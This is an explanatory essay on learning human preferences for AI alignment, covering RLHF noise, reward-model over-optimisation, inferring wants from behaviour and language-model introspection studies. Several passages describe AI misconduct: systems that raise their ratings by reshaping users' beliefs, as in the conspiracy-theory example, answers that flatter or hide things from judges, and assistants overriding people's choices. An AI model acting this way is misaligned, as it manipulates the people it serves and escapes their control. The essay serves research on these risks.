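The researcher then generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from larger and larger samples. With half the judgements reversed, the training data contained no information about which answers people preferred, and the answers the model scored highest were no better than answers picked at random. Yet their scores kept rising with sample size, as we would expect from the optimiser's curse.

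"Better" here means better according to a reward model trained on the original judgements. So the experiment shows what happens when a score differs from those judgements, but it can't show whether the judgements were right.

Someone's judgements about particular options may also be weak evidence of what matters to them more generally. In *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, Hegemann, Villa and colleagues (2026) imagine an assistant that answers a lecturer's email. A student asks for an extension after a family emergency, and the assistant refuses because the lecturer has refused extensions before, but the lecturer would have granted this one. Even if the earlier refusals were right, they didn't show how much the lecturer cared about a student in serious trouble.

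Hegemann and colleagues cite a review of 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Of those papers, 82% treated preferences as a stand-in for values and 79% neither defined nor described values. Their own questionnaire asks users how well a system seems to understand and act on what matters to them. This is a broader judgement than "A is better than B", but it is still the user's judgement.

### Answers with no preference behind them

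The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every output has some *u*, even if the judge has never cared about it either way. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many of the responses collected for RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They write a person's hidden preference between two options as 0, 1 or ∅, where ∅ means she has none. Someone with no preference still gives an answer, and a developer who sees only that answer can't tell whether it reflects a preference.

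Their concern comes from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were only weakly related. Many seemed to have no opinion and to answer anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four kinds:

| Response | What lies behind it | What to do with it |
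|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A preference put together on the spot from whatever stands out | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Confusion, carelessness or a badly designed task | Fix the task or screen the judges |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though perhaps not fully formed | Train on it |

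To tell them apart, they propose checking whether a person gives the same answer at another time, with different wording, or with the options in a different order. They also suggest comparing her answers to related questions. Such checks needn't cost much; in their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

Few existing datasets allow these checks, because people rarely rate the same output twice. Ghafouri and colleagues found two that allow some of them: PRISM, in which people rated answers from AI systems, and PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were. The researchers paired similar prompts rated by the same person and counted a difference of at least 15 points between the ratings, on a scale of about 100, as an inconsistency. They report inconsistencies in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

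The PRISM figure is hard to interpret. An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold counts 43,933 pairs and reports inconsistencies in 54.9% of them. The AI's answer was also the same in only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs, and someone who gives different scores to different answers needn't be inconsistent.

Better evidence comes from 44 pairs of ratings in which the same person scored the same answer from the same system to the same prompt. The two scores differed by 35 points on average. One person rated "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 pairs as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine preference that wasn't fully formed.

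One constructed preference concerned a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The same person rated it 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. In an example of an artefact, someone gave ratings of 47 and 1 to an answer that merely repeated the prompt.

The researchers chose these 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could think of a plausible preference. They classified all 18 cases involving greetings and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but they had treated such content as a sign that there was no preference to have. Someone could find a cheerful greeting pleasant the first time and irritating the third, in which case her scores would be accurate reports of a want that changed.

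PluriHarms compared people's harm ratings for prompts that the researchers considered equivalent. Two of these prompts asked, in different technical terms, how to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One person rated the first at 100 and the second at 0. Across three equivalent pairs, 16.7% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The analysis included only seven pairs, four of which weren't equivalent, and a single researcher decided how each pair should compare. Still, a 100-point gap between such similar requests is hard to explain as a difference in what the person wanted.

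Ghafouri and colleagues also argue that inconsistency distorts the overall results. They measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, compared with random selections of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the judges rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the other half did. They present this gap as the effect of removing the less consistent judges, but if the halves are equal in size, removing those judges would raise the overall average by only about half that amount.

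A person's ratings can vary within a theme without being inconsistent. If the theme contains both mild and shocking prompts, someone who rates them 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 may be judging them more carefully than someone who rates them all at 90.

Ghafouri and colleagues claim that removing inconsistent judges reverses the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. In their appendix, they simulate panels of five judges. The verdict changed for 17 prompts when the panels included only the more consistent judges and for 11 when they included only the less consistent ones. It isn't clear how these counts produce 18.6%. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or weighting judges by consistency improves reward models.

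Their general point doesn't depend on these figures, because the answers to "Hello" and the reactor prompts show that a rating can be a poor guide to any lasting want. But the checks measure stability, not accuracy. As with the engineer's snap ratings, a person who makes the same mistake every time will pass. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will also pass, though the developers may have meant "informative". A person whose wants have changed will fail even if she was right both times.

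A constitutive theorist can accept most of this and say that the person who rated the greeting at 10 and at 100 had no settled want, as she did about the arbitrary prices. Ghafouri and colleagues think developers can reasonably train on some unstable answers, for example by treating someone's choice of A over B in 75% of contexts as a weak preference.

### Changing the judge

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's judgements fit a formula, whereas developers have so far tried to fit a formula to the judgements. They showed people the totals or the shortfalls for the clips being compared, trained them to judge by one or the other, or changed the wording of the question. Showing the figures and training people brought their judgements close to the model the researchers had chosen. Changing the question had significant effects only in some cases.

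The researchers say they aimed to change how people express what they want without changing what they want. That is plausible when the task has known rewards, as it did when they showed people the figures. For ordinary wants, there is no such list of rewards to check. If a company trains its judges to pick shorter answers, a detective theorist can ask whether the judges now report their wants more or less accurately. Someone who thinks judgements settle wants has to say that the judges now want shorter answers.

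If people's judgements determine what they want, an AI system that can change those judgements creates a problem, because it can satisfy people's wants by changing what they want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this with a model in which a person's ratings depend on a state of mind, *θ*, that the system can influence. *θ* covers anything that affects the ratings, including preferences, beliefs and emotions.

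In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now rates this at −100. Once he has changed, he rates each further conspiracy theory at +100. Suppose that showing him nothing would score 0 throughout. If the system shows him conspiracy theories three times, the total depends on whose ratings count:

| Whose ratings count | Total over three steps |
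|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | +100 |
| Bob as he was at the start | −300 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +300 |

A system that maximises Bob's ratings at each step will therefore change him if it looks at least three steps ahead. If only his final ratings count, it will change him even if it looks just one step ahead.

Carroll and colleagues argue that current methods resemble these objectives, though the comparison simplifies somewhat. Recommendation systems that learn from clicks are closest to using people's ratings at each step. RLHF for chatbots is closer to using people's final ratings, because judges compare answers after reading them. An answer that flatters a judge or hides something from her can earn a high score by changing how she judges it.

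Making the system more short-sighted doesn't always help. A system that optimises only for the next click may choose clickbait, while one that optimises over a longer period can learn that clickbait eventually puts people off.

A constitutive theorist can reply that the system should go by what Bob wants now. His present ratings count against changing him, just as the engineer's ratings counted against reading the recruiter's brochure. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his ratings, it will try to keep him that way and, if he later recovers, to change him back.

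Carroll and colleagues also describe Derek, who wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If he became one, he would hate it. A system that goes by his original ratings will encourage him to become a poet and then keep him writing for as long as it can.

On the detective view, Bob's ratings are evidence of what he wants, so changing them is tampering with evidence. If a system has information showing that it caused his enthusiasm, it shouldn't use that enthusiasm to infer what he wanted. This is a good reply if Bob has picked up false beliefs but his underlying wants haven't changed. But the system might have changed his wants too. His new ratings would then match his new wants, and the detective theorist would have to choose between the old Bob's wants and the new Bob's.

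An endorsement theorist can say that the system should use the ratings Bob would give after good reflection. Carroll and colleagues include a version of this proposal and see nothing wrong with it if someone can pick the right ratings. But picking them requires judging which state of mind to trust, and the numbers don't show which. The same numbers could describe a boy who dreads his first piano lesson and is delighted with every later one, and in his case the influence can seem desirable. Even the right ratings could lead the system to change Bob into someone who no longer shared them, as Derek's would if they were the ones to trust.

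Carroll and colleagues suggest one rule that doesn't require choosing between a person's possible selves. The system may act only if every self would rate the results at least as highly as those of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, it should choose one where no other policy would be better for one self without being worse for another. A tutor or therapy chatbot might still help people under this rule. In Bob's case, the only policy that passes is doing nothing, and Carroll and colleagues think such a result may be a reason to ask whether to build the system at all.

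## Telling a mistaken judgement from an unusual want

Anyone who treats judgements or choices as evidence of a separate want has to decide which of them are mistakes. Suppose a man eats salad at noon and cake at midnight every day, though he could have either food at either time. He may want to eat healthily but weaken when he is tired, or he may just like salad for lunch and cake before bed. An assistant trying to help him should hide the cake in the first case but not in the second.

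Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that nobody can settle this just by watching him. They describe a person by a reward function *R*, which here stands for what he wants, and a planner *p*, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner contains all his skills, biases and weaknesses. His policy, *π*, is a complete list of what he does in every situation. A planner and a reward function fit him if

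*p(R) = π*

Here are five pairs that fit the man with the cake:

| Planner | Reward function | What he wants at midnight |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect: takes whatever has the highest reward | 1 for salad at noon and cake at midnight, 0 otherwise | Cake |
| Perverse: takes whatever has the lowest reward | −1 for salad at noon and cake at midnight, 0 otherwise | Salad |
| Indifferent: takes salad at noon and cake at midnight whatever the rewards | 0 for everything | Neither |
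| Weak at night: takes the highest at noon and the lowest at midnight | 1 for salad and 0 for cake at both times | Salad |
| Weak at noon: takes the lowest at noon and the highest at midnight | −1 for salad and 0 for cake at both times | Cake |

Under the perverse planner, he always wants the other meal and always chooses the wrong one. The indifferent planner produces the same behaviour from any reward function, so his behaviour can't rule any of them out.

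The last two pairs are opposites. For any planner *p*, Armstrong and Mindermann define an opposite planner, −*p*, which reverses the sign of every reward and then does what *p* would do. Since −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), every pair that fits the behaviour has an opposite that fits equally well and attributes the opposite wants. The opposite pair can be plausible. Perhaps the man loves cake and eats salad at noon only because his colleagues are watching.

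Observing him for longer wouldn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what he would do in every situation. If he locked the fridge at six every evening, that wouldn't settle what he wants either, though most people would conclude that he wants to avoid the cake. Locking the fridge is one more thing he does, and a planner that makes mistakes about what he eats could also make mistakes about when he locks the fridge. The same is true of his saying "I wish I hadn't eaten that".

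Armstrong and Mindermann use Everitt and colleagues' proof about corrupted rewards to show that an assistant that has to act without knowing what the man wants can do very badly. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function that fits the man's behaviour would make its loss at least half the largest possible loss.

### Why simplicity doesn't help

The natural reply is that perverse and indifferent planners are silly and we should prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function.

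In any pair that fits the man, applying the planner to the reward function gives his behaviour, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for his behaviour. But once we have a program for his behaviour, a few extra lines will produce any of the first three pairs in the table. For the perfect planner, those lines give a reward of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else, then pick the action with the highest reward. These three pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits him can be. The mirror-image twin of a pair is about as simple as the pair itself, because its program needs little more than two extra minus signs.

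The explanation we had in mind is at best only as simple as the absurd ones. A planner that always chooses what it wants least is no more complicated than one that always chooses what it wants most, whereas Kripke's sceptic had to propose a rule more complicated than addition.

Armstrong and Mindermann suspect that the sensible explanation is less simple than its rivals, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. They ask, for example, why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This is only a conjecture, but they don't need it to show that we can't use simplicity to choose between a reward function and its negative.

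The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol "0", but they would already need to know which pair was sensible. Simplicity still fails to identify the sensible pair if we count a program's running time as well as its length.

### Mistakes that behaviour can't reveal

None of this shows that the man can't be mistaken. If he wants salad at midnight, eating the cake is a mistake, whether or not anyone can find out. The proof concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour, so it doesn't count against the detective view of what wants are. It doesn't support the theory that his choices fix his wants, either. That theory assumes he plans perfectly, and his behaviour supports that assumption no more than it supports the alternatives.

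To choose a pair, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They think people must share many of these assumptions, since people often agree about one another's mistakes.

An observer also has to separate wants from beliefs, as with the man who may have taken his water for gin. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes some assumptions that help. Beliefs are easier to infer if we can assume we know the wants, as with a server who gets 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing. Economists often assume instead that people's beliefs match the facts, which is a strong assumption. But some predictions about how people would act in new circumstances are the same whichever explanation is right, so a shop deciding how much cake to stock may not need to know why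 the man buys it.

Evidence from inside the man's head might distinguish a mistaken judgement from an unusual want, which his behaviour can't do. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. If she wants money, she may have worked out from the cards that Bob is probably beaten. If she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win a lot, she may have judged from his confidence that he has the better hand.

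Suppose we could read the program that Alice runs. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's manner and calls when that chance is below half, she seems to want Bob. But this inference works only if the quantity labelled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning. Signals in a brain have no labels, so a neuroscientist would have to work out what each one represented before using it to decide what Alice wanted.

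### Assuming particular biases

We can choose between explanations by assuming that people make certain kinds of mistake and not others. The formula for noisy choice in the previous section allows only for random slips, so it works badly for mistakes that recur. If, one time in eight, the man picks the food he wants less, he would almost never eat cake thirty nights in a row unless he wanted it more. Someone using this formula would conclude that he wants the cake, however much he regrets eating it.

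Even random slips can be useful to an observer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to get what she wants, and whose average shortfall shrinks to zero over time. In general, an observer can recover only her preferred action in each situation, because her mistakes may not reflect how much she minds them. If she makes small mistakes more often than large ones, as the noise formula requires, the observer can estimate the rest of her preferences too. But it is strange to assume that someone who makes mistakes fits that formula exactly, because she would have to know the value of every action perfectly.

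Other models include specific biases. Suppose that eating the cake gives the man 4 units of pleasure at once and 9 units of nausea eight hours later, and that he divides anything *t* hours away by 1 + 0.25*t*. At noon, the prospect of cake at midnight is worth

*4/4 − 9/6 = −0.5*

so he asks his wife to hide it. At midnight, it is worth

*4 − 9/3 = +1*

so he finds it and eats it. Without the discounting, the cake would be worth −5. If steep discounting is a bias, the cake is a mistake. But his behaviour would be the same if he simply cared more about pleasure that was close at hand. The model describes how his ranking changes between noon and midnight, and someone still has to decide that the change is a fault in his planning and not a change in what he wants.

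Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate wants and decision-making flaws together. They had language models play three games in which players' interests conflict, giving the models 24 different sets of priorities to act on. Their statistical model allows for discounting, short-sighted planning, repeating the last move and occasional random choices. It predicted new choices better than a version that assumed perfect planning, and the priorities it recovered broadly matched the ones in the instructions. Accurate predictions can't show that it separated wants from flaws correctly, because a mirror-image twin would predict the same choices. The match with the instructions is better evidence, but that check isn't available for someone like the man with the cake, whose priorities weren't given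 to him in instructions we can read.

An assistant that assumes people are biased has a reason to take control from them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if an assistant is confident about what someone wants and thinks that person is bad at getting it, the assistant can usually get them more of it by overriding their choices. It will override them just as confidently if it believes they want the opposite of what they want.

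### Asking people which choices were mistakes

The man could tell us. If he says every morning that he shouldn't have eaten the cake, most people would take that as good evidence that he made a mistake. An assistant could use such remarks to learn how his planning goes wrong.

The cost is that we have to trust his view of his own mistakes, and such views are unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky of choices like these:

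| Situation | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 for certain | 10% chance of $2,500,000, 89% chance of $500,000, 1% chance of nothing |
| 2 | 11% chance of $500,000, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $2,500,000, otherwise nothing |

Many people prefer the certain $500,000 in the first situation and the chance of $2,500,000 in the second. According to the standard theory of rational choice, this is inconsistent, because the situations differ only in that both options in the first include an extra 89% chance of $500,000, which shouldn't affect which option is better. Slovic and Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers.

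Armstrong and Mindermann add that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, that the order of questions can change what people say about their own values, and that people are partly blind to their own biases. If we go by the man's own verdict, we therefore also have to choose when and how to ask him. He may call the cake a mistake at eight in the morning, then call that verdict joyless at midnight. An endorsement theorist would still need an account of good reflection to choose between the two verdicts.

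### Looking for agreement

An observer could instead compare several kinds of evidence. Suppose the man's words, his fridge lock and his mood the next day all suggest that he wants salad at midnight. If these are independent and each is right 80% of the time, all three will be right with probability 0.8³ = 0.512 and all three wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. If we had no view beforehand, the odds that he wants salad would be 64 to 1.

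But the 80% is an assumption. If each kind of evidence were right only 20% of the time, the same agreement would make the odds 64 to 1 that he wants cake. The three kinds may not be independent either. A man might lock the fridge, criticise himself and feel guilty because his doctor has frightened him about sugar, not because of anything he wants.

Different kinds of evidence often disagree. Abels and colleagues also gave their language models 15 standard tests of preferences about matters such as fairness and the environment. The estimated preferences didn't consistently predict how the models played the games, although a statistical model fitted to one game predicted play in the others with some success. This doesn't show that the tests were wrong, because a test that isolates one concern may measure it more cleanly, while a game may be a better guide to what happens when concerns compete.

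### The dispute in economics

Economists who use choices to measure how well off people are have the same problem. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The median student valued the mug at $3.12. Among other students, who were given the mug first and could sell it back, the median price was $7.12. Owning a mug for a few minutes is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

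In 2009, Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious criterion, on which an option *x* is better for a person than *y* if she never chooses *y* when *x* is available, whatever the circumstances. If we treat the two median prices as one person's, she is better off with the mug than with $2, and better off with $9 than with the mug. The criterion doesn't rank the mug against $5, because her choice depends on whether she already has the mug.

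The criterion stays close to what people choose and needs no theory of their hidden wants, but it often gives no answer, especially when we suspect a mistake. It doesn't rank salad and cake for the man who chooses salad at noon and cake at midnight, at least if we count cake as the same option at both times. Bernheim and Rangel allow economists to leave out some choices, for example when there is independent evidence that a person misunderstood her options. The criterion would rank salad higher if we left out the man's midnight choice and cake higher if we left out his noon choice, but we would need a reason to leave out either.

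Many behavioural economists go further and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen if nothing had distorted her reasoning, a method known as preference purification. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler use it to defend policies that "nudge" people towards better choices. They describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

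Infante and colleagues object that this assumes each person contains a rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychology that only gets in its way. Nobody explains how this agent thinks or why its preferences would be consistent.

In one of their examples, which resembles the man with the cake, workers chose a snack to receive a week later. They were more likely to pick an unhealthy one, such as a Mars bar, if they chose late in the afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier, than if they chose just after lunch. The time of day seems a poor reason for choosing differently, but we can't infer from this whether a Mars bar or a healthier snack, such as an apple, is the more rational choice. Someone with perfect attention could consider both fully and still want the Mars bar. Asking what someone with perfect self-control would choose helps only if we have already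 decided that choosing the Mars bar is a failure of self-control.

Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are clear mistakes. When energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers often fail to pick the cheapest, and we can safely assume that they would rather pay less. We can check their choice against an objective ranking by price, but we have no such ranking for apples and Mars bars.

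*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. On this account, purified preferences needn't belong to an inner agent. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but it doesn't tell us which preferences to keep. The man would be equally consistent if he wanted salad at both times or cake at both times.

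According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, economists' approaches differ mainly in how they get from the preferences people show to the ones that count for welfare. Some require the preferences that count to stay the same in every context, while others defer to the consumer. If the man's real preference can't depend on the time of day, at least one of his meals is a mistake, but neither has to be a mistake if we defer to him.

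### Values and surface features

The same problem affects AI systems that learn from a user's choices. Suppose someone always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant could conclude that she wants good explanations or that she wants family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a test built around cases like this.

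Researchers showed language models 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. For example, the user might always prefer a system that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally. The researchers then swapped the styles, so that the system that avoids harm wrote informally and the one that promotes justice wrote formally, and asked the model to predict the user's choice. A model that always based its prediction on the value would score 1, and one that guessed would score 0.5.

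The nine models scored 0.30 on average, so they usually followed the surface feature. All scored below 0.5, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Seeing 40 choices helped no more than seeing five. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the average to 0.33, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 0.25. The newest model dates from April 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

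The user's choices fit both explanations perfectly, so the models' predictions count as errors only if we assume that people's values matter more to their choices than style does. Ashkinaze and colleagues defend that assumption partly with Frankfurt's idea that some desires are ones people want to have, which in effect builds the endorsement view into the scoring. They admit that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, since values don't always guide choices. In one check, the researchers told people which value the user preferred, and those people predicted the choice that matched it in 91% of 200 trials. The models had to work out the user's preferred value, so the 91% isn't a human score on the same task.

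The low scores after explicit instructions are stronger evidence of a mistake. A model instructed to follow the value should have scored well above 0.5 if it could identify that value. The models did well when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so they seem to have trouble inferring a value from examples.

### When the model of the judge is wrong

Even someone who knows which considerations matter to a judge can be wrong about how the judge combines them. Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 1 if it is both sound and novel, and 0 otherwise. She reviews 50 papers that are both, 10 that are only sound and 40 that are only novel. An analyst assumes that her rating is a weighted sum:

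*rating = a × soundness + b × novelty*

The best fit gives soundness a weight of about 0.69 and novelty about 0.17. The analyst would conclude that she cares four times as much about soundness, although she treats the two exactly alike. The weights differ only because she happened to see more papers that were novel but unsound. The analyst would also predict a rating of 0.69 for a sound but unoriginal paper, and might think her actual rating of 0 was a mistake.

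Kitch and Shah prove in *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) that such errors can occur and that more elaborate versions of the weighted sum can also fail badly. Their method assumes only that a better score on one criterion never lowers the overall rating. It stays close to a weighted sum only when the data support one.

One test of the method used hotel ratings from Tripadvisor, where people had rated their whole stay and six aspects of it, such as location and cleanliness. Compared with a weighted sum of the six ratings, the method eliminated 54% to 69% of the error that a better model could remove. Total prediction error fell by only 8% to 12%, because most of it came from variation that the six ratings couldn't explain. The improvement therefore matters more for understanding what guests in general care about than for predicting any one guest's rating.

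Kitch and Shah also analysed 75,859 reviews of papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Reviewers scored each paper's soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4 and gave an overall rating from 0 to 10. An extra point on one criterion added about 0.4 to the overall rating when the other scores were low, but about 1.2 when they were high. Reviewers generally give little credit for a big contribution in an unsound paper, but a reviewer who does this might look biased to someone who assumed that the overall rating was a weighted sum of the three scores.

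They then compared each overall rating with the one that reviewers in general would have given for the same three scores. They call this gap "commensuration bias", and its median was about 0.8 points. In a simplified model that accepts the papers with the highest average ratings, replacing every rating with the typical one would change about 16% of decisions. Many papers were close to the cut-off, so small changes in ratings could change many decisions. In the same model, about 30% of decisions would change if one randomly chosen reviewer moved her rating by one level.

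The gap measures only how unusual a rating is, although the word "bias" suggests a mistake. A reviewer who misread the form and one who cares more about originality than her colleagues could have the same gap. Kitch and Shah acknowledge that a reviewer can have good reasons to depart from the norm, such as a consideration the three criteria leave out.

Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, survey research that treats disagreement as something an AI system should represent rather than average away as noise. In their example of what averages can hide, 80% of people in one group prefer A to B, and 20% do in another group of the same size. A system that swaps the two groups still predicts correctly that half of all the people prefer A.

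For peer review, Kitch and Shah suggest using large gaps to flag reviews for someone to examine before deciding whether to adjust the rating. Conference organisers have already done something similar, alerting the people who handle those papers so they can look more closely at the reviews.

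## Checking language models' reports against preferences trained into them

Researchers can train a language model to choose according to preferences they have picked, then ask it what it prefers and check the answer. The trained preferences give them something close to an independent record of what the model wants, which was missing in the case of the man with the cake.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They invented 100 sets of preferences and assigned each to a character with one kind of decision to make. Macbeth, for example, was choosing a flat and Thor a refrigerator. Every option had five attributes, such as a flat's floor area and ceiling height, and each attribute had a random weight *w* between −100 and 100. An option's score was

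*w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅*

where each *x* is the option's level on one attribute, adjusted to a common scale. The character always took the option with the higher score.

Suppose Macbeth's weights are −80 for floor area and 50 for quiet, and two flats differ only in these two attributes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the first flat has 0.9 for floor area and 0.8 for quiet, so it scores −72 + 40 = −32. The second has 0.3 and 0.5, so it scores −24 + 25 = 1. Macbeth chooses the second flat, though it is smaller and noisier.

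The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) the models on 50 example choices by each character, none of which mentioned the weights. The models then made 5,000 new choices, which the researchers used to estimate the weights the models had learned. These closely matched the intended weights, with correlations of 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

In separate conversations, the researchers showed the models more pairs of options and asked how heavily they were weighting each attribute, without asking for a choice. They averaged ten answers for each character. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. For GPT-4o, the reports therefore account for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights (0.54²).

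Some of the shortfall may come from error in estimating the learned weights. If 20% of the variation in the estimates were noise, even perfect reports would correlate with them at only about 0.89 (√0.8). The reported correlation of 0.54 would then correspond to about 0.60 with the true weights, so noise on that scale would explain only a small part of the gap.

Training the models to report their preferences made their reports more accurate. Plunkett and colleagues trained them on the correct weights for half the characters and tested them on the other half, then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. Reports also improved for 100 new characters whose preferences nobody had trained into the models, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers mention that the best result for people on a similar task is about 0.80.

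Developers have since released much more capable models, so these correlations aren't limits on what current systems can do.

### Good choices, bad reports

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment with newer models whose internal workings researchers can inspect. The largest Qwen3 model they tested learned to choose as intended before its reports matched its choices. After 1,000 training steps, its choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its own choices at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

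Two smaller Qwen3 models chose well, but their reports were less accurate than guessing and tended to run opposite to the weights behind their choices. Atkinson and colleagues don't know why. In the Gemma-4 family, the larger of two models could learn to report accurately, but its reports either improved along with its choices or stayed poor.

These reports are detectors of the weights in the sense that we can score them against a separate measurement and find them wrong. A view on which a report makes itself true can't explain the model at step 1,000, when its report of the weights disagreed with the weights measured from its choices, and the choices were good enough evidence to show that the report was wrong.

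The failure also depended on how the researchers asked. When they let the large Qwen3 model reason before answering, its reports were fairly accurate throughout training, though they tested this on only one training run. As with the engineer's two-second answer, an inaccurate quick report doesn't show that a slower one would be inaccurate too.

### Right answers without self-access

A model might report its weights correctly without any access to itself, for instance by relying on the common-sense knowledge that most people want a quiet flat. Choosing the weights at random largely rules this out. When Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, which hadn't learned the weights, the answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

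Common sense is harder to rule out for the 100 new characters. A model that chooses cereal for Jean Valjean has to rely on its general ideas about what such a person would like, and it could use the same ideas to answer a question about the weights. The improvement from 0.46 to 0.71 may therefore show only that training taught the model to turn those ideas into more accurate numbers.

A model could also infer its preferences from choices it can see. *Aligning to Illusions* describes a version of the choice-blindness test in which a researcher told 15 models they had picked options they hadn't. DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false choice 1.5% of the time when its earlier reasoning was still in the conversation, but 51.7% of the time when only its answer was. It seems to have been checking the text. Six of the models caught nearly every swap with or without their earlier reasoning. Plunkett and colleagues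 avoided this problem by never asking for choices and weights in the same conversation.

Another possibility is that fine-tuning taught the models both how to choose for Macbeth and what to say about Macbeth's tastes. Plunkett and colleagues accept that this could explain their results. They raise a similar possibility about an earlier experiment by Jan Betley and colleagues, *Tell me about yourself* (2025), which trained models on examples of risky or cautious choices. The models could then describe themselves as risk-seeking or risk-averse, though no training example had described them that way. The models may have had access to the tendency, or the training may have produced the description as a side effect.

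Very small changes to a model can produce such descriptions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that the simplest kind of add-on to a model's weights was enough, and that adding a single fixed pattern to the model's internal activity could reproduce the full effect on behaviour.

Atkinson and colleagues looked for a shared cause. They made 32 pairs of models, each pair trained on the same new character. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. For each model, the researchers estimated how much each part of the newly trained add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting. They compared the two patterns on a measure that is 1 if the same parts matter in the same proportions and around 0 if the patterns are unrelated. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

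The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the add-on's effect. This is good evidence that their choices and reports shared more machinery.

But every accurate reporter was built on the model from step 3,000 and every inaccurate one on the model from step 1,000, so the two groups could differ in other ways. Among 100 characters within the earlier model, accurate reports correlated only weakly with shared machinery, at about 0.2. The scores also overlap too much to identify individual models reliably. An accurate reporter with a low score might have learned the right answers separately from the weights that drive its choices.

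In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) call Plunkett and colleagues' experiment the most carefully controlled positive result in the field. But they set a higher standard for introspection in the strong sense, which they think requires a model to represent its own states as its own. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold could be very accurate without representing its states this way.

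Researchers pushed language models towards a concept either by directly altering their internal activity or by using an unusual prompt. Four models often mistook the prompt for a direct alteration, even after being told to distinguish the two. Their reports seem to have reflected that something was odd, rather than what had been done to them.

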